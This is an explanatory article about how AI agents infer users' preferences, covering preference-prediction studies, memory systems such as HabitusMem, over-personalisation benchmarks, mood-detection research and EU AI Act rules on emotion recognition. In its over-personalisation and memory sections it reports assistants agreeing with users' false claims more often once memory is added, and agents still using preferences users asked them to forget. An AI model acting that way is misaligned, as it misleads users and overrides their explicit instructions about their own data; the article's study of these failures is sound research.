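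The participants wrote their rules after weeks of using the system, yet the rules were hardly more useful than knowing how often each person ticked a box. The participants may still have been right about themselves. Someone may sincerely want every introduction to follow the structure of an academic paper, but that rule doesn't show whether they want a section on datasets. Of the 0.080 points lost between past choices and written rules, 0.052 were lost when GPT-5 reduced the choices to five rules of its own. So about two thirds of the loss seems to come from using five general rules at all, and the rest from people describing themselves less well than the model did.

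Examples of past choices kept more of the detail. When GPT-5 received only the ten past choices most relevant to the new question, it scored 0.685, as high as with the full history. This is useful for designing an agent's memory, although scores were slightly lower in similar tests with 50 or 100 relevant choices.

In a follow-up, a model proposed new actions for questions that 18 of the participants wrote themselves. These participants ticked 86% of the actions based on their past choices, 82% of those based on the question alone, with no personal information, and 74% of those based on their written rules. People may tick whatever looks familiar, and Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising for ticks could reinforce this habit without making the reports more useful.

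Longer self-descriptions can fail in the same way. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then asked them what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas. A model predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly after reading the interviews and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the most common answer got 40.7%. A second model checked the errors and found that in 85% of them, the interview contained nothing that pointed to the person's actual choice. The interviews did help the model guess people's personality types.

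### The same questions five months later

Eighteen participants returned after five months and chose again for four of their earlier questions. Balepur and colleagues measured test–retest agreement, which is how consistently a person gives the same answer when asked again, by treating each second choice as a prediction of the first. This gave a macro-F1 of 0.672. GPT-5, using the participants' past choices, predicted the original choices about as well, scoring 0.664 on the same items.

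If the participants ticked about 68% of the actions both times, a score of 0.672 means that they changed their answers on about 29% of the actions. If they had ticked at random at the same rate, they would have changed their answers on about 44%.

Participants' consistency scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Each person repeated only about 32 choices, so even if everyone were equally consistent, chance would probably spread the scores from about 0.5 to 0.85. Some of the difference between people is therefore probably real, but the individual scores are rough. GPT-5 did better than some inconsistent participants' own second answers and worse than those of the most consistent participants, so its errors were not the same as the participants' errors.

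Participants' reasons suggest that many of the changes were deliberate. One participant first wanted a report to explain AI hallucinations as a mismatch between statistical distributions, but five months later was "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another first wanted a report on fall detection to start with concise definitions because these were "perfect for their audience". The second time, this participant planned to read the report personally and did not need a fall defined.

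The second participant's disposition may not have changed. On both occasions, they could have wanted terms defined when a report was for other people. The context changed, but the question didn't reflect that.

### How far a change of mind limits prediction

A model given the same history and the same question on two occasions will give the same answer both times, so it must be wrong at least once whenever the user changes their mind. If users change 29% of their choices, the model can be right at most about 86% of the time across the two occasions, no matter how long the history is.

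This limit is well above the 71% of choices on which participants gave the same answer twice, because a person's second answer is itself an unreliable predictor. Suppose someone wants definitions only in reports for other people, which make up 80% of their reports. Two reports chosen at random will call for the same answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is this person's test–retest agreement. But a model that has learned only the usual answer, and always includes definitions, will be right 80% of the time. A model that is also given each report's intended reader can be right every time.

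So test–retest agreement is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy, but not a strict upper limit. Low agreement shows that the answer depends on more than the person and the question, and that a longer history of the same kind will not fully supply the missing information. A model can still exceed the agreement rate by learning what the person usually wants, and can improve further by learning their present purpose.

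GPT-5's score therefore doesn't show that it had extracted everything useful from the history. GPT-5 also had an advantage over the participants' second answers, because it learned from choices made in the same five weeks as those it predicted.

### Simulated people scored against their own repeat answers

Researchers use the same measure to evaluate digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. They divide the twin's accuracy by the person's test–retest agreement. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a score of 1 means the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later.

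In an early example, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They originally reported a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. A later revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds survey answers to the interviews, which raises the score to about 92%. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached 88% with a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions.

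*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers a comparison closer to an assistant's work. In this study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two AI answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one of which used memories about them. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. The table shows how each model compares with people's repeat answers and with a simple baseline that uses no personal information:

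| Study | Time before repeat | Baseline | Model | Person's repeat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 2 weeks | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2 weeks | 59.2% | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, strong preferences | 3 days | 55.0% | 72.8% | 73.9% |
| Balepur and colleagues (macro-F1) | 5 months | 0.497 | 0.664 | 0.672 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies use different scoring methods and baselines. For example, Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for close answers, while Park and colleagues give credit only for an identical survey answer.

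A ratio such as 88% can mislead because it doesn't account for the baseline. In the study by Toubia and colleagues, random guessing would already achieve 72% of people's own consistency. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the baseline and people's repeat answers the model closes. By that measure, the twins close 56% of the gap in that study and 67% in the one by Park and colleagues.

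A model can also come close to people's own consistency while capturing little of what makes each person different. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* applied the same weights to everyone, and its two largest weights favoured more headings and longer answers. It was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident. Researchers asked twice gave the same answer only 73.9% of the time, but that figure comes from just 46 comparisons, and people are probably more consistent on clear cases too.

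Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much the personal information adds. They invited the people in Toubia and colleagues' dataset to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their twins. Average accuracy was 0.748 for the twins, 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random answers therefore came from knowing how people answer in general. The personal information did help the twins distinguish between people, but the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled was only about 0.20.

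Predicting people's attitudes better also doesn't guarantee predicting their choices better. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys greatly improved predictions of survey answers but not of decisions in games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic information alone. People's own decisions differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The games are probably the more relevant test for an agent that spends its user's money.

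### Changes of purpose, mood and mind

The five-month repeat covered only 72 questions, all from computer scientists. These participants were paid to choose among other people's questions, whereas most people ask an assistant for help with something they need. They may have had to imagine a purpose each time, which could have made their choices less consistent than if they had been preparing a report for their own work. Requests for dinner might be more or less consistent than these choices.

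The study also cannot separate a change of purpose from a change of mood, because it did not record how participants felt. A tired participant might refuse a section of mathematical detail and sincerely explain that they only need an overview, even though they would have wanted the section after a good night's sleep.

Other changes may reflect no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined people's ratings of AI replies, including some identical replies that the same person rated more than once. One person gave a simple greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to errors such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled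 view. These labels rest largely on judgements about the content, since no one can tell from two numbers why someone changed their mind. The 44 cases were all inconsistent ratings, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general.

In a better test, researchers would tell participants who the report is for and what it is for, keep both the same on each occasion, and record how tired participants are. Repeating some choices within the same hour would show how much people's answers vary before their purpose or state has had time to change. If participants changed their minds more often when their tiredness differed between occasions, that would be evidence that their state affects their choices.

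An agent can use a report's purpose before anyone runs that test. A user can simply say "this is for my students," and the agent can then decide whether to include the definitions. Whether it should interrupt the user to ask about the purpose depends on how much harm a wrong report would do.

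## Memory systems that separate passing states from lasting tastes

Suppose the user who normally orders spicy noodles chooses something bland on Monday and Tuesday, then tells the agent on Wednesday to "get me some dinner". The agent has to decide what the two bland orders imply about tonight and what to remember for next month. The user may have had a stomach upset, which would be over by then, or their taste may have changed, which would still affect what they want.

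### How an assistant's memory works

Most memory systems follow four steps, which Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out in *MemSyco-Bench*:

1. **Extract.** After a conversation, a language model picks out information worth keeping, such as "loves spicy food".
2. **Store.** The software saves it outside the model, usually as short pieces of text.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, the software searches for related memories.
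4. **Generate.** The software adds those memories to the request, and the model reads both before it answers or acts.

The third step usually relies on similarity, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Similarity*. An embedding model turns the request and every stored memory into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then compares them:

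similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the vector for the request and m the vector for a memory. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software ranks the memories by score and puts the top few into the model's prompt.

If a user asks for dinner on Wednesday, the three top-scoring memories might be "loves spicy food", "ordered plain soup on Monday" and "asked for something bland on Tuesday". All three score well because they are about dinner, and they would score just as well if the user made the same request next month. "Bland food this week" and "no longer likes spice" differ mainly in how long they apply, which a list of remembered facts doesn't include.

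Cleaning up the list of memories can make the problem worse. If the software replaces "loves spicy food" with "prefers bland food" on the basis of two evenings, it discards years of evidence. If it keeps both, the model has no way to tell which is current. Adding dates helps only a little, because the newest memory may best predict what the user wants tonight but be a poor predictor for next month.

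A memory can also be on topic but wrong for the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant retrieves a memory that the user likes music with a strong rhythm, so it recommends fast tracks.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that research on memory systems focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

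### What two bland orders say about tonight and next month

There are three likely explanations for the bland orders. The user's taste may have changed for good, they may be having a bad week because of illness or exhaustion, or nothing may have changed and the two orders are chance. With some invented figures, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Bland on any one evening | Bland on both evenings | Probability afterwards |
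|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed taste | 5% | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| Bad week | 20% | 90% | 81% | 77% |
| Chance | 75% | 10% | 1% | 4% |

Multiplying the probability beforehand by the probability of two bland orders gives 0.0405, 0.162 and 0.0075, which add up to 0.21. Dividing each by 0.21 gives the 19%, 77% and 4% in the last column.

The user will probably want bland food tonight, since both of the likelier explanations predict it:

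0.19 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 ≈ 0.87

By next month the bad week will be over, so only a changed taste still predicts bland food:

0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1 ≈ 0.25

The agent should therefore order soup tonight and still choose a spicy restaurant for a dinner next month. The same two orders support both choices because the bad week affects only tonight's meal. Before Monday, the chance of a bland order was 30% for an evening this week and 14% for one next month. The two orders raised those chances to 87% and 25%.

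More bland orders this week would not help the agent tell a bad week from a changed taste. Bland orders are equally likely under both explanations, so a bad week stays four times as likely as a changed taste however many arrive. After five in a row, the probabilities would be 80% for a bad week and 20% for a changed taste. An order next month would be much more informative. If it was also bland, the probability of a changed taste would rise from 19% to 68%. A remark such as "my stomach is off" could settle the question at once.

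These results assume that the user won't be having another bad week next month and that the user freely chose both meals. If bad weeks are as common next month as they are now, the chance of a bland order then is 39%, though noodles are still the better guess. If the agent chose Tuesday's meal by repeating Monday's order, it has only one piece of evidence, and the chance that the user wants bland food tonight falls from 87% to 70%.

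### HabitusMem's records

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system based on similar reasoning. Its name comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of habitus, meaning dispositions that last but that new experience can revise. The theory treats memory as the assistant's belief about the user, and updates it like this:

bₜ(zₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | zₜ) ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(zₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁

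Here zₜ is everything that shapes what the user wants at time t, including lasting dispositions, present circumstances and explicit constraints. The belief bₜ assigns a probability to each possible z, and oₜ is the latest observation, such as an order. The integral adjusts the previous belief for possible changes since then, such as a bad week ending. The term p(oₜ | zₜ) then gives more weight to the values of z that best predict the new observation. In the dinner example, Monday's and Tuesday's orders change the belief through p(oₜ | zₜ), while the forecast for next month uses only the integral.

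HabitusMem does not actually compute these probabilities. Lu and colleagues call the equation a rationale for the design. In practice, a language model called the writer reads the user's history and the current request, then writes a short list of records for a second model, the agent. Each record has four fields. For the user with the bland orders, they might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
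|---|---|---|---|
| Loves spicy food | Said so twice, many orders | Usual dinners | Active |
| Wants bland food | Orders on Monday and Tuesday | This week | Active |

The assistant can use the evidence field to distinguish a well-established taste from a guess based on one order. The scope describes the situations in which a preference applies. The status is "active", "superseded" if a later preference has replaced it, or "retracted" if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it.

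None of the three statuses means "suspended until the user feels better". If the user is only having a bad week, marking the love of spice as superseded would be a mistake, so the writer has to put the time limit in the scope field. It must also infer from two orders, without the 77% and 19% figures, whether "this week" is the right limit.

It helps that the writer produces new records for each request and includes only the relevant ones. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the records for a dinner order include the user's bland diet and the address of the hospital where the user is working late, but leave out a one-off instruction about oat milk and a vegetarian preference that applies only with the user's partner. The same approach could include "wants bland food" for tonight's dinner and omit it from a booking for next month.

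### How the writer learns

The memory writer is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, with additional training. It first learned the format from 1,598 sample memories written by a larger model. It then trained on 18,529 examples that paired a history and a request with the correct records. In each example, the researchers put the preference that the request depended on at the top of the list.

In the second stage, the writer practised four tasks:

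- writing records directly from a history;
- updating existing records when new conversations arrive;
- selecting the records that help answer a question;
- selecting the exact details needed for a purchase or booking, such as a size or an address.

The agent that reads the records needs no training, so the same writer can work with different agents.

The writer can't learn much about passing states from the training examples. Lu and colleagues used three templates for the top record in the list, which is the most important. The templates cover active, updated and retracted preferences, and all three set the scope to "always". The writer can learn narrower scopes, such as a week, only from the other records.

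### Results against other memories and the full history

Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on two benchmarks. The first, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 invented people with more than 20,000 preferences in total, most of which they reveal indirectly. For example, someone might mention what they like to eat in an email they ask a chatbot to polish. Each of the 5,000 test questions has four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user.

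The second, *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests something closer to the work of a personal agent. The agent orders deliveries, finds local services and arranges travel for 56 invented users, whose preferences change between tasks. It must infer these preferences from past conversations and records of browsing and orders.

Each column of the table compares HabitusMem with the best of five rival memory systems, with two large models as agents. The VitaBench figures average four attempts at each of 771 tasks.

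| What the agent received | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2, DeepSeek | VitaBench 2.0, Qwen | VitaBench 2.0, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 26.6% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Best rival memory | 48.9% | 43.8% | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 32.9% | 35.7% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% | 31.2% |

HabitusMem outperformed all five rivals, and on PersonaMem-v2 it captured about three quarters or more of the benefit of reading the full history. Its records had a median length of 515 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), compared with 31,855 for the history. But the rivals did not include the memory that Jiang and colleagues trained for their own benchmark. That memory scored 55% with a different model.

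Lu and colleagues emphasise that HabitusMem was more consistent than the full history because it completed a VitaBench task on all four attempts more often. The difference was one task out of 771 with Qwen and about 14 with DeepSeek. Even when Qwen received a list of the user's true preferences, it averaged only 33.3%, so most of its failures had causes other than poor memory.

The gains on PersonaMem-v2 came mainly from teaching the writer to use the current question. Without the question, accuracy fell from 53.7% to about 40% with Qwen. Removing the training on updating records, the part closest to the equation, raised accuracy to 54.4% with Qwen and lowered it to 47.3% with DeepSeek. Adding the evidence, scope and status fields improved accuracy by less than two points. The three additional training tasks improved VitaBench scores by 3 to 5 points, but the researchers did not test each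 task separately on that benchmark.

A set of small tests shows more directly what the fields achieve. Each covered ten topics and changed one detail of a user's history:

| What the history contained | Correct answers with Qwen | Correct answers with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| A preference that applies only with a partner, when the user is alone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| A preference that a newer one replaced | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
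| A preference that the user asked the assistant to forget | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The writer correctly recorded the limited scope and the request to forget in all ten cases, but the agents often used the preference anyway. A good record is therefore not enough if the agent reading it ignores the scope or status. None of these tests involved a preference that would lapse by itself, so they don't show how HabitusMem would handle the bland week.

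### When a memory gets in the way

Over-personalisation means using information about a user when it is irrelevant, outdated or unwelcome. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with 1,700 problems about 20 users. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, while others test whether the assistant agrees with a false claim or keeps returning to the same few facts. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval and 40.5 with a more elaborate system.

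Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model without memory cannot bring up an irrelevant fact about the user, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims fell from 81 to 39 with simple retrieval. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Several fixes reduced the problem, but the most effective ones made the assistants worse at using memories when they should.

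Feng and colleagues gave models a request and a preference, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, should support the answer or should dominate it. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly for each kind of problem:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
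| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Three of the four models did worse than random guessing on preferences they should have ignored, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but the smallest model scored lowest, and four models are too few to establish a trend. These models are now old, though the newer ones in PairPref also tended to follow preferences that did not apply.

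Their remedy resembles the calculation about bland orders. For each thing the user might want, the model estimates how likely someone who wanted it would be to phrase the request that way. For example, someone who wanted energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping. The method raised accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the known bad answers from a commercial assistant.

Of these problems, outdated preferences most resemble the bland week. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes short-term interests, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, and tests whether assistants stop using them once they expire. GPT-5.5 still used the expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it kept a written summary of the user, and in 51.4% with Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves facts by similarity. The best system scored 53.7% on the whole benchmark, which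 also covers recommendations and tasks such as replying to friends.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "over-personalization tax" for the loss of restraint that can come with better use of personal information. On three tests of restraint, replacing the full history with a written summary lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75.4% to 71.0% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0% to 69.9%. Developers therefore have to test a memory system with the model that will use it.

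Better retrieval alone would not solve the problem. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, a memory system found both the old preference and its replacement 99% of the time, but the small model Qwen3-8B answered correctly only 24% of the time. With the same memory system, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 73% of the time. Telling the larger model to use memory cautiously helped it resist misleading memories, but lowered its scores by 13% to 21% when it should have personalised its answer.

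Zhang and colleagues found that storing user traits such as impatience in memory changed the settings that agents chose for unrelated and sometimes risky tasks. The failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50%. If an assistant recorded one irritable evening as "the user is impatient", a passing mood could cause such errors for months.

### What the benchmarks reward

Feng and colleagues reviewed four earlier benchmarks and found that all tested only whether an assistant follows a stored preference. Xiang and colleagues similarly criticize most tests for assuming that a retrieved memory should help. An assistant that always applied what it remembered could do well on such tests and still order a user's usual noodles on a bad evening when they want something else.

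PersonaMem-v2 has some of this problem. Its designers kept only questions they judged impossible to answer correctly without the user's history. The benchmark includes requests to forget a preference, but no ordinary questions for which the history is irrelevant. The filter was also imperfect, since Qwen scored 44.6% without any memory, compared with 25% for random guessing. On knowledge questions, Qwen did better with no memory (64%) than with the full history (52%).

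Newer benchmarks reward restraint, but many use a language model to judge the answers. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested five such judges on answers with known errors. People recognised 94.4% of the cases in which an assistant had failed to use a relevant preference, while the best judge recognised 63.9%. The judges labelled about a quarter of these answers as using too much personal information, the opposite of the real error. Small differences in judged scores are therefore weak evidence. That includes the differences for HabitusMem on VitaBench, where the 9-billion-parameter model underlying its writer also simulated the user and graded the results.

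A fair test would pair each problem where a preference applies with one where it doesn't, and weight both equally. An assistant that always used the preference would then score 50%, as would one that never used it. For example, both problems could start with the same history of a week of bland meals, followed by a request for dinner tonight in one and a booking for next month in the other.

### Whether simulated users have moods

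The simulated users in VitaBench have preferences that can appear, disappear or take a new form between tasks, but they don't have moods. One user, for example, avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition. The designers could represent a bad week by adding a preference for bland food and deleting it later, but nothing in the simulation makes the user recover. The bad week also wouldn't make the user write shorter messages and decline invitations, which might help an agent recognise it.

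PersonaMem-v3 starts from real behaviour on social media, but its method probably removes most traces of mood. To protect users' privacy, each history in the source data is drawn from the pooled activity of about ten people with similar interests, so one simulated evening may combine the actions of several people in different moods. When Jiang and colleagues built personalities from these histories, they treated mood as a reason to doubt that an action revealed anything lasting about the user. That makes sense for finding lasting tastes, but it discards the information an agent would need to learn how those tastes vary with mood.

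Of the 1,554 lasting patterns of interest examined, 77% grew stronger through repetition, 13% faded, 8% were new and 1% were short bursts. These figures describe changes over 30 days in what people looked at, so they do not show how often a person's wishes change for one evening.

Other tests also leave out mood. CUPID's invented users want different things with different colleagues, but not in different moods. DRACULA had real participants who changed their answers, but it did not record how they felt.

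A simulated user's mood only needs to be a hidden state that changes from day to day, affects both what the user wants and how they write, and eventually passes. The table of noodles and soup would be enough to start with. Each evening, the simulation would set the user to rested or exhausted, generate their messages and orders accordingly, and score the agent on the value of the dinner it chose. For some users, the simulation could also replace the table with a new one, so that the agent had to distinguish a bad week from a lasting change in taste.

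Such a test would show whether an agent can learn rules that the test's designers invented, but not whether real people follow them. If every simulated user wanted soup when tired, an agent could score well by assuming that everyone does, although the research on fatigue gives little reason to expect such a uniform effect in real people.

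## Detecting mood and fatigue, and the European Union's limits on it

The designers of a simulation know each evening's mood because they chose it, but a personal agent would have to infer a real user's mood from signals such as the wording of messages, tone of voice, facial expression, typing patterns, sleep, heart rate and calendar. Researchers usually test such inferences against what people report when an app asks how they feel at that moment.

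### Telling people apart and telling evenings apart

As with people's own forecasts, a detector can do well on this test just by identifying which people are generally gloomier, without distinguishing any one user's bad evenings from their good ones.

Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, studied 242 outpatients in Berlin with conditions such as depression and anxiety disorders. For two weeks, the patients wore a smartwatch and rated eight times a day how sad, anxious, angry or guilty they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers matched 19,792 of these ratings with the previous two hours of data on heart rate, steps, sleep and location, and with the time of day and the weather. They trained models on the first 80% of each person's ratings and tested them on the rest:

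| What the prediction used | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The average of all patients | 0.943 |
| Sensors, time and weather, with the same model for everyone | 0.932 |
| Each patient's own average | 0.600 |
| Each patient's own level, plus sensors, time and weather | 0.596 |

Using each patient's own average, which requires no sensor, provides about 99% of the improvement from the first row to the last. By a rough calculation from the published scores, sensors, time and weather together explained less than 2% of the remaining variation. In the study by Moeck and colleagues, which had different participants, people's own forecasts from the night before explained about 5% of such variation.

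The sensors also did not help with 24 patients who were not in the models' training data. The errors ranged from 0.857 to 0.934, about the same as guessing the overall average (0.874). Guessing the average of the first 80% of each patient's own ratings reduced the error to 0.682. An agent would therefore learn more about a new user by asking questions for a couple of weeks than from a watch.

Phones did slightly better in a study of ordinary adults. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) collected two weeks of location, call and screen data from 133 people who rated their feelings five times a day. For negative feelings, the best guess from a person's own average was off by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, and the full model by 0.62. For positive feelings, the errors were 0.71 and 0.70, a difference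 that could be due to chance.

The improvement for negative feelings is about 8% of the variation left after accounting for each person's average. The phone data may account for only part of that improvement, because the model also used people's earlier ratings. But no detector could have explained all the variation within a person, because Zhu and colleagues estimated that more than a third of it was measurement noise.

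Other results sound more impressive because they use an easier comparison. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports better-than-chance predictions on 12 of 15 questions for 50 depressed people whose data was not used to train the models. A model could achieve this by predicting that people who move very little tend to feel worse in general, without detecting any one person's bad evenings.

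Sensors may still work well for some people. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* points out that mixed results overall do not rule out useful patterns in particular individuals. An agent would have to test this for its own user, with that user's average as the benchmark.

Neither Hammelrath's study nor Zhu's tested fatigue separately. Zhu and colleagues asked people how sluggish they felt, but combined the answers with ratings of sadness, worry and frustration. A watch might detect tiredness better than sadness, since it records how long someone slept, but these results can't confirm that.

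### Wording, typing, faces and voices

A user's wording can change without a matching change in mood. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) reports a pilot trial in which people using a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills came to write more positively than people using a general chatbot, but the two groups' self-reported moods did not differ significantly. The pilot may have been too small to detect a difference in mood, or the exercises may have encouraged people to write more positively. An agent that reads a user's work email would face a similar problem, because people write cheerful messages to clients even when they feel terrible.

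*EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset from people's own Android phones, includes typing speed and the pauses between keys as possible signs of emotional state. These are easy to record but harder to interpret, because someone may type slowly for other reasons, such as holding a coffee.

*Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used phone cameras to capture smiles during ordinary phone use. More intense smiling was weakly associated with more physical activity and more exposure to light, with coefficients of about 0.04 for both. These results are little evidence that a camera can identify a bad mood, because the associations are weak and because activity and light exposure are not feelings.

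The main objection to emotion recognition is that expressions do not correspond reliably to emotions, a problem that better cameras and microphones would not solve. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) note that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. They list three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. For example, an angry person may not frown, and a person who frowns may be concentrating. A pattern found in one group of people may not hold in another.

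An agent could avoid part of this problem by comparing a user's voice with how that user normally sounds. But it still couldn't tell whether a user with a quiet, flat voice was sad, had a cold or was trying not to wake a baby.

### When most alarms are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 70% of the evenings when a user's mood is low and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If the user's mood is low on one evening in five, 100 evenings would look like this:

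| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Other evenings | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Only 14 of the 30 alarms (47%) are right. Ordinary evenings outnumber low ones four to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrong alarms than right ones. The detector is right on about 78 evenings overall, while an agent that always assumed the user's mood was fine would be right on about 80.

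If low mood occurred on one evening in ten, as exhaustion does in the dinner example, only 28% of the alarms would be right. The agent would be justified in replacing the noodles with soup only if more than 50% of them were right.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. Two detectors like this one would both flag about 13 evenings in 100, and about 75% of those alarms would be right, though the pair would catch only half of the low evenings. In practice, one cause can affect several signals. A user who stays home with a cold moves less, sleeps more and sounds flat, so the watch, phone and microphone could all produce the same false alarm.

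Even 47% is higher than the evidence supports. If feelings and predictions both follow a bell curve and a detector flags 30 evenings in 100, one as informative as the detector Zhu and colleagues tested would be right in about 30% of its alarms. One like Hammelrath and colleagues' would be right in about 24%. Flagging evenings at random would be right 20% of the time.

### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

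The European Union's AI Act regulates only some of these inferences, depending on the data used and what is inferred. It defines an emotion recognition system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

This definition covers voice, face and heart rate. It also covers typing patterns, according to the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. Another law firm, CMS, explains that under the same guidelines the ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover emotions inferred from written text, because text is not biometric data. The definition therefore includes an agent that infers sadness from how fast a user types, but not one that infers it from what they type.

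Fatigue also falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Recital 18, one of the passages that explain the Act, lists emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Commission's draft gives the example of a car that monitors the driver's eyes for signs of falling asleep.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that signs of pain or fatigue can be mistaken for emotions in practice, and that the Act does not distinguish mood from emotion. The Commission's draft does treat mood as covered, since its examples include a smartwatch "mood monitor". Under the draft, developers also cannot avoid the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude".

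Inferring a physical state may still fall under another rule. The draft treats software as high-risk if it uses biometric data to sort people by their health, such as by detecting early disease from a patient's walk. An agent that inferred illness from a watch's data might fall under that rule, although ordinary tiredness is fairly different from the disease in the example.

### The ban at work and the duties elsewhere

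The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Workers and students depend on the people who would monitor them, so it is hard for them to refuse. *Recital 44* exempts systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons.

The Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that they do not cover general monitoring of wellbeing, such as detecting stress or burnout, and that "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing fraud. The ban also covers recruitment, and the Dutch data protection authority thinks it extends to people working from home.

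Elsewhere, emotion recognition is allowed, but since 2 August 2026 deployers have had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* reports that the final guidelines, published on 20 July, give a wearable that infers mood as an example. People must be notified no later than when the system first analyses them, and notice does not make a banned use lawful.

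The duty falls on deployers, which McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* defines as organisations, or individuals acting professionally, that use an AI system in their own operations. Someone who uses an agent to order dinner at home is not a deployer, but the company that runs the agent may be. A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

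The Act also classifies permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, so it must meet further requirements such as human oversight. These were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. The postponement did not affect the ban in workplaces and education or the duty to inform people.

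### An assistant that reads messages, voice and a watch

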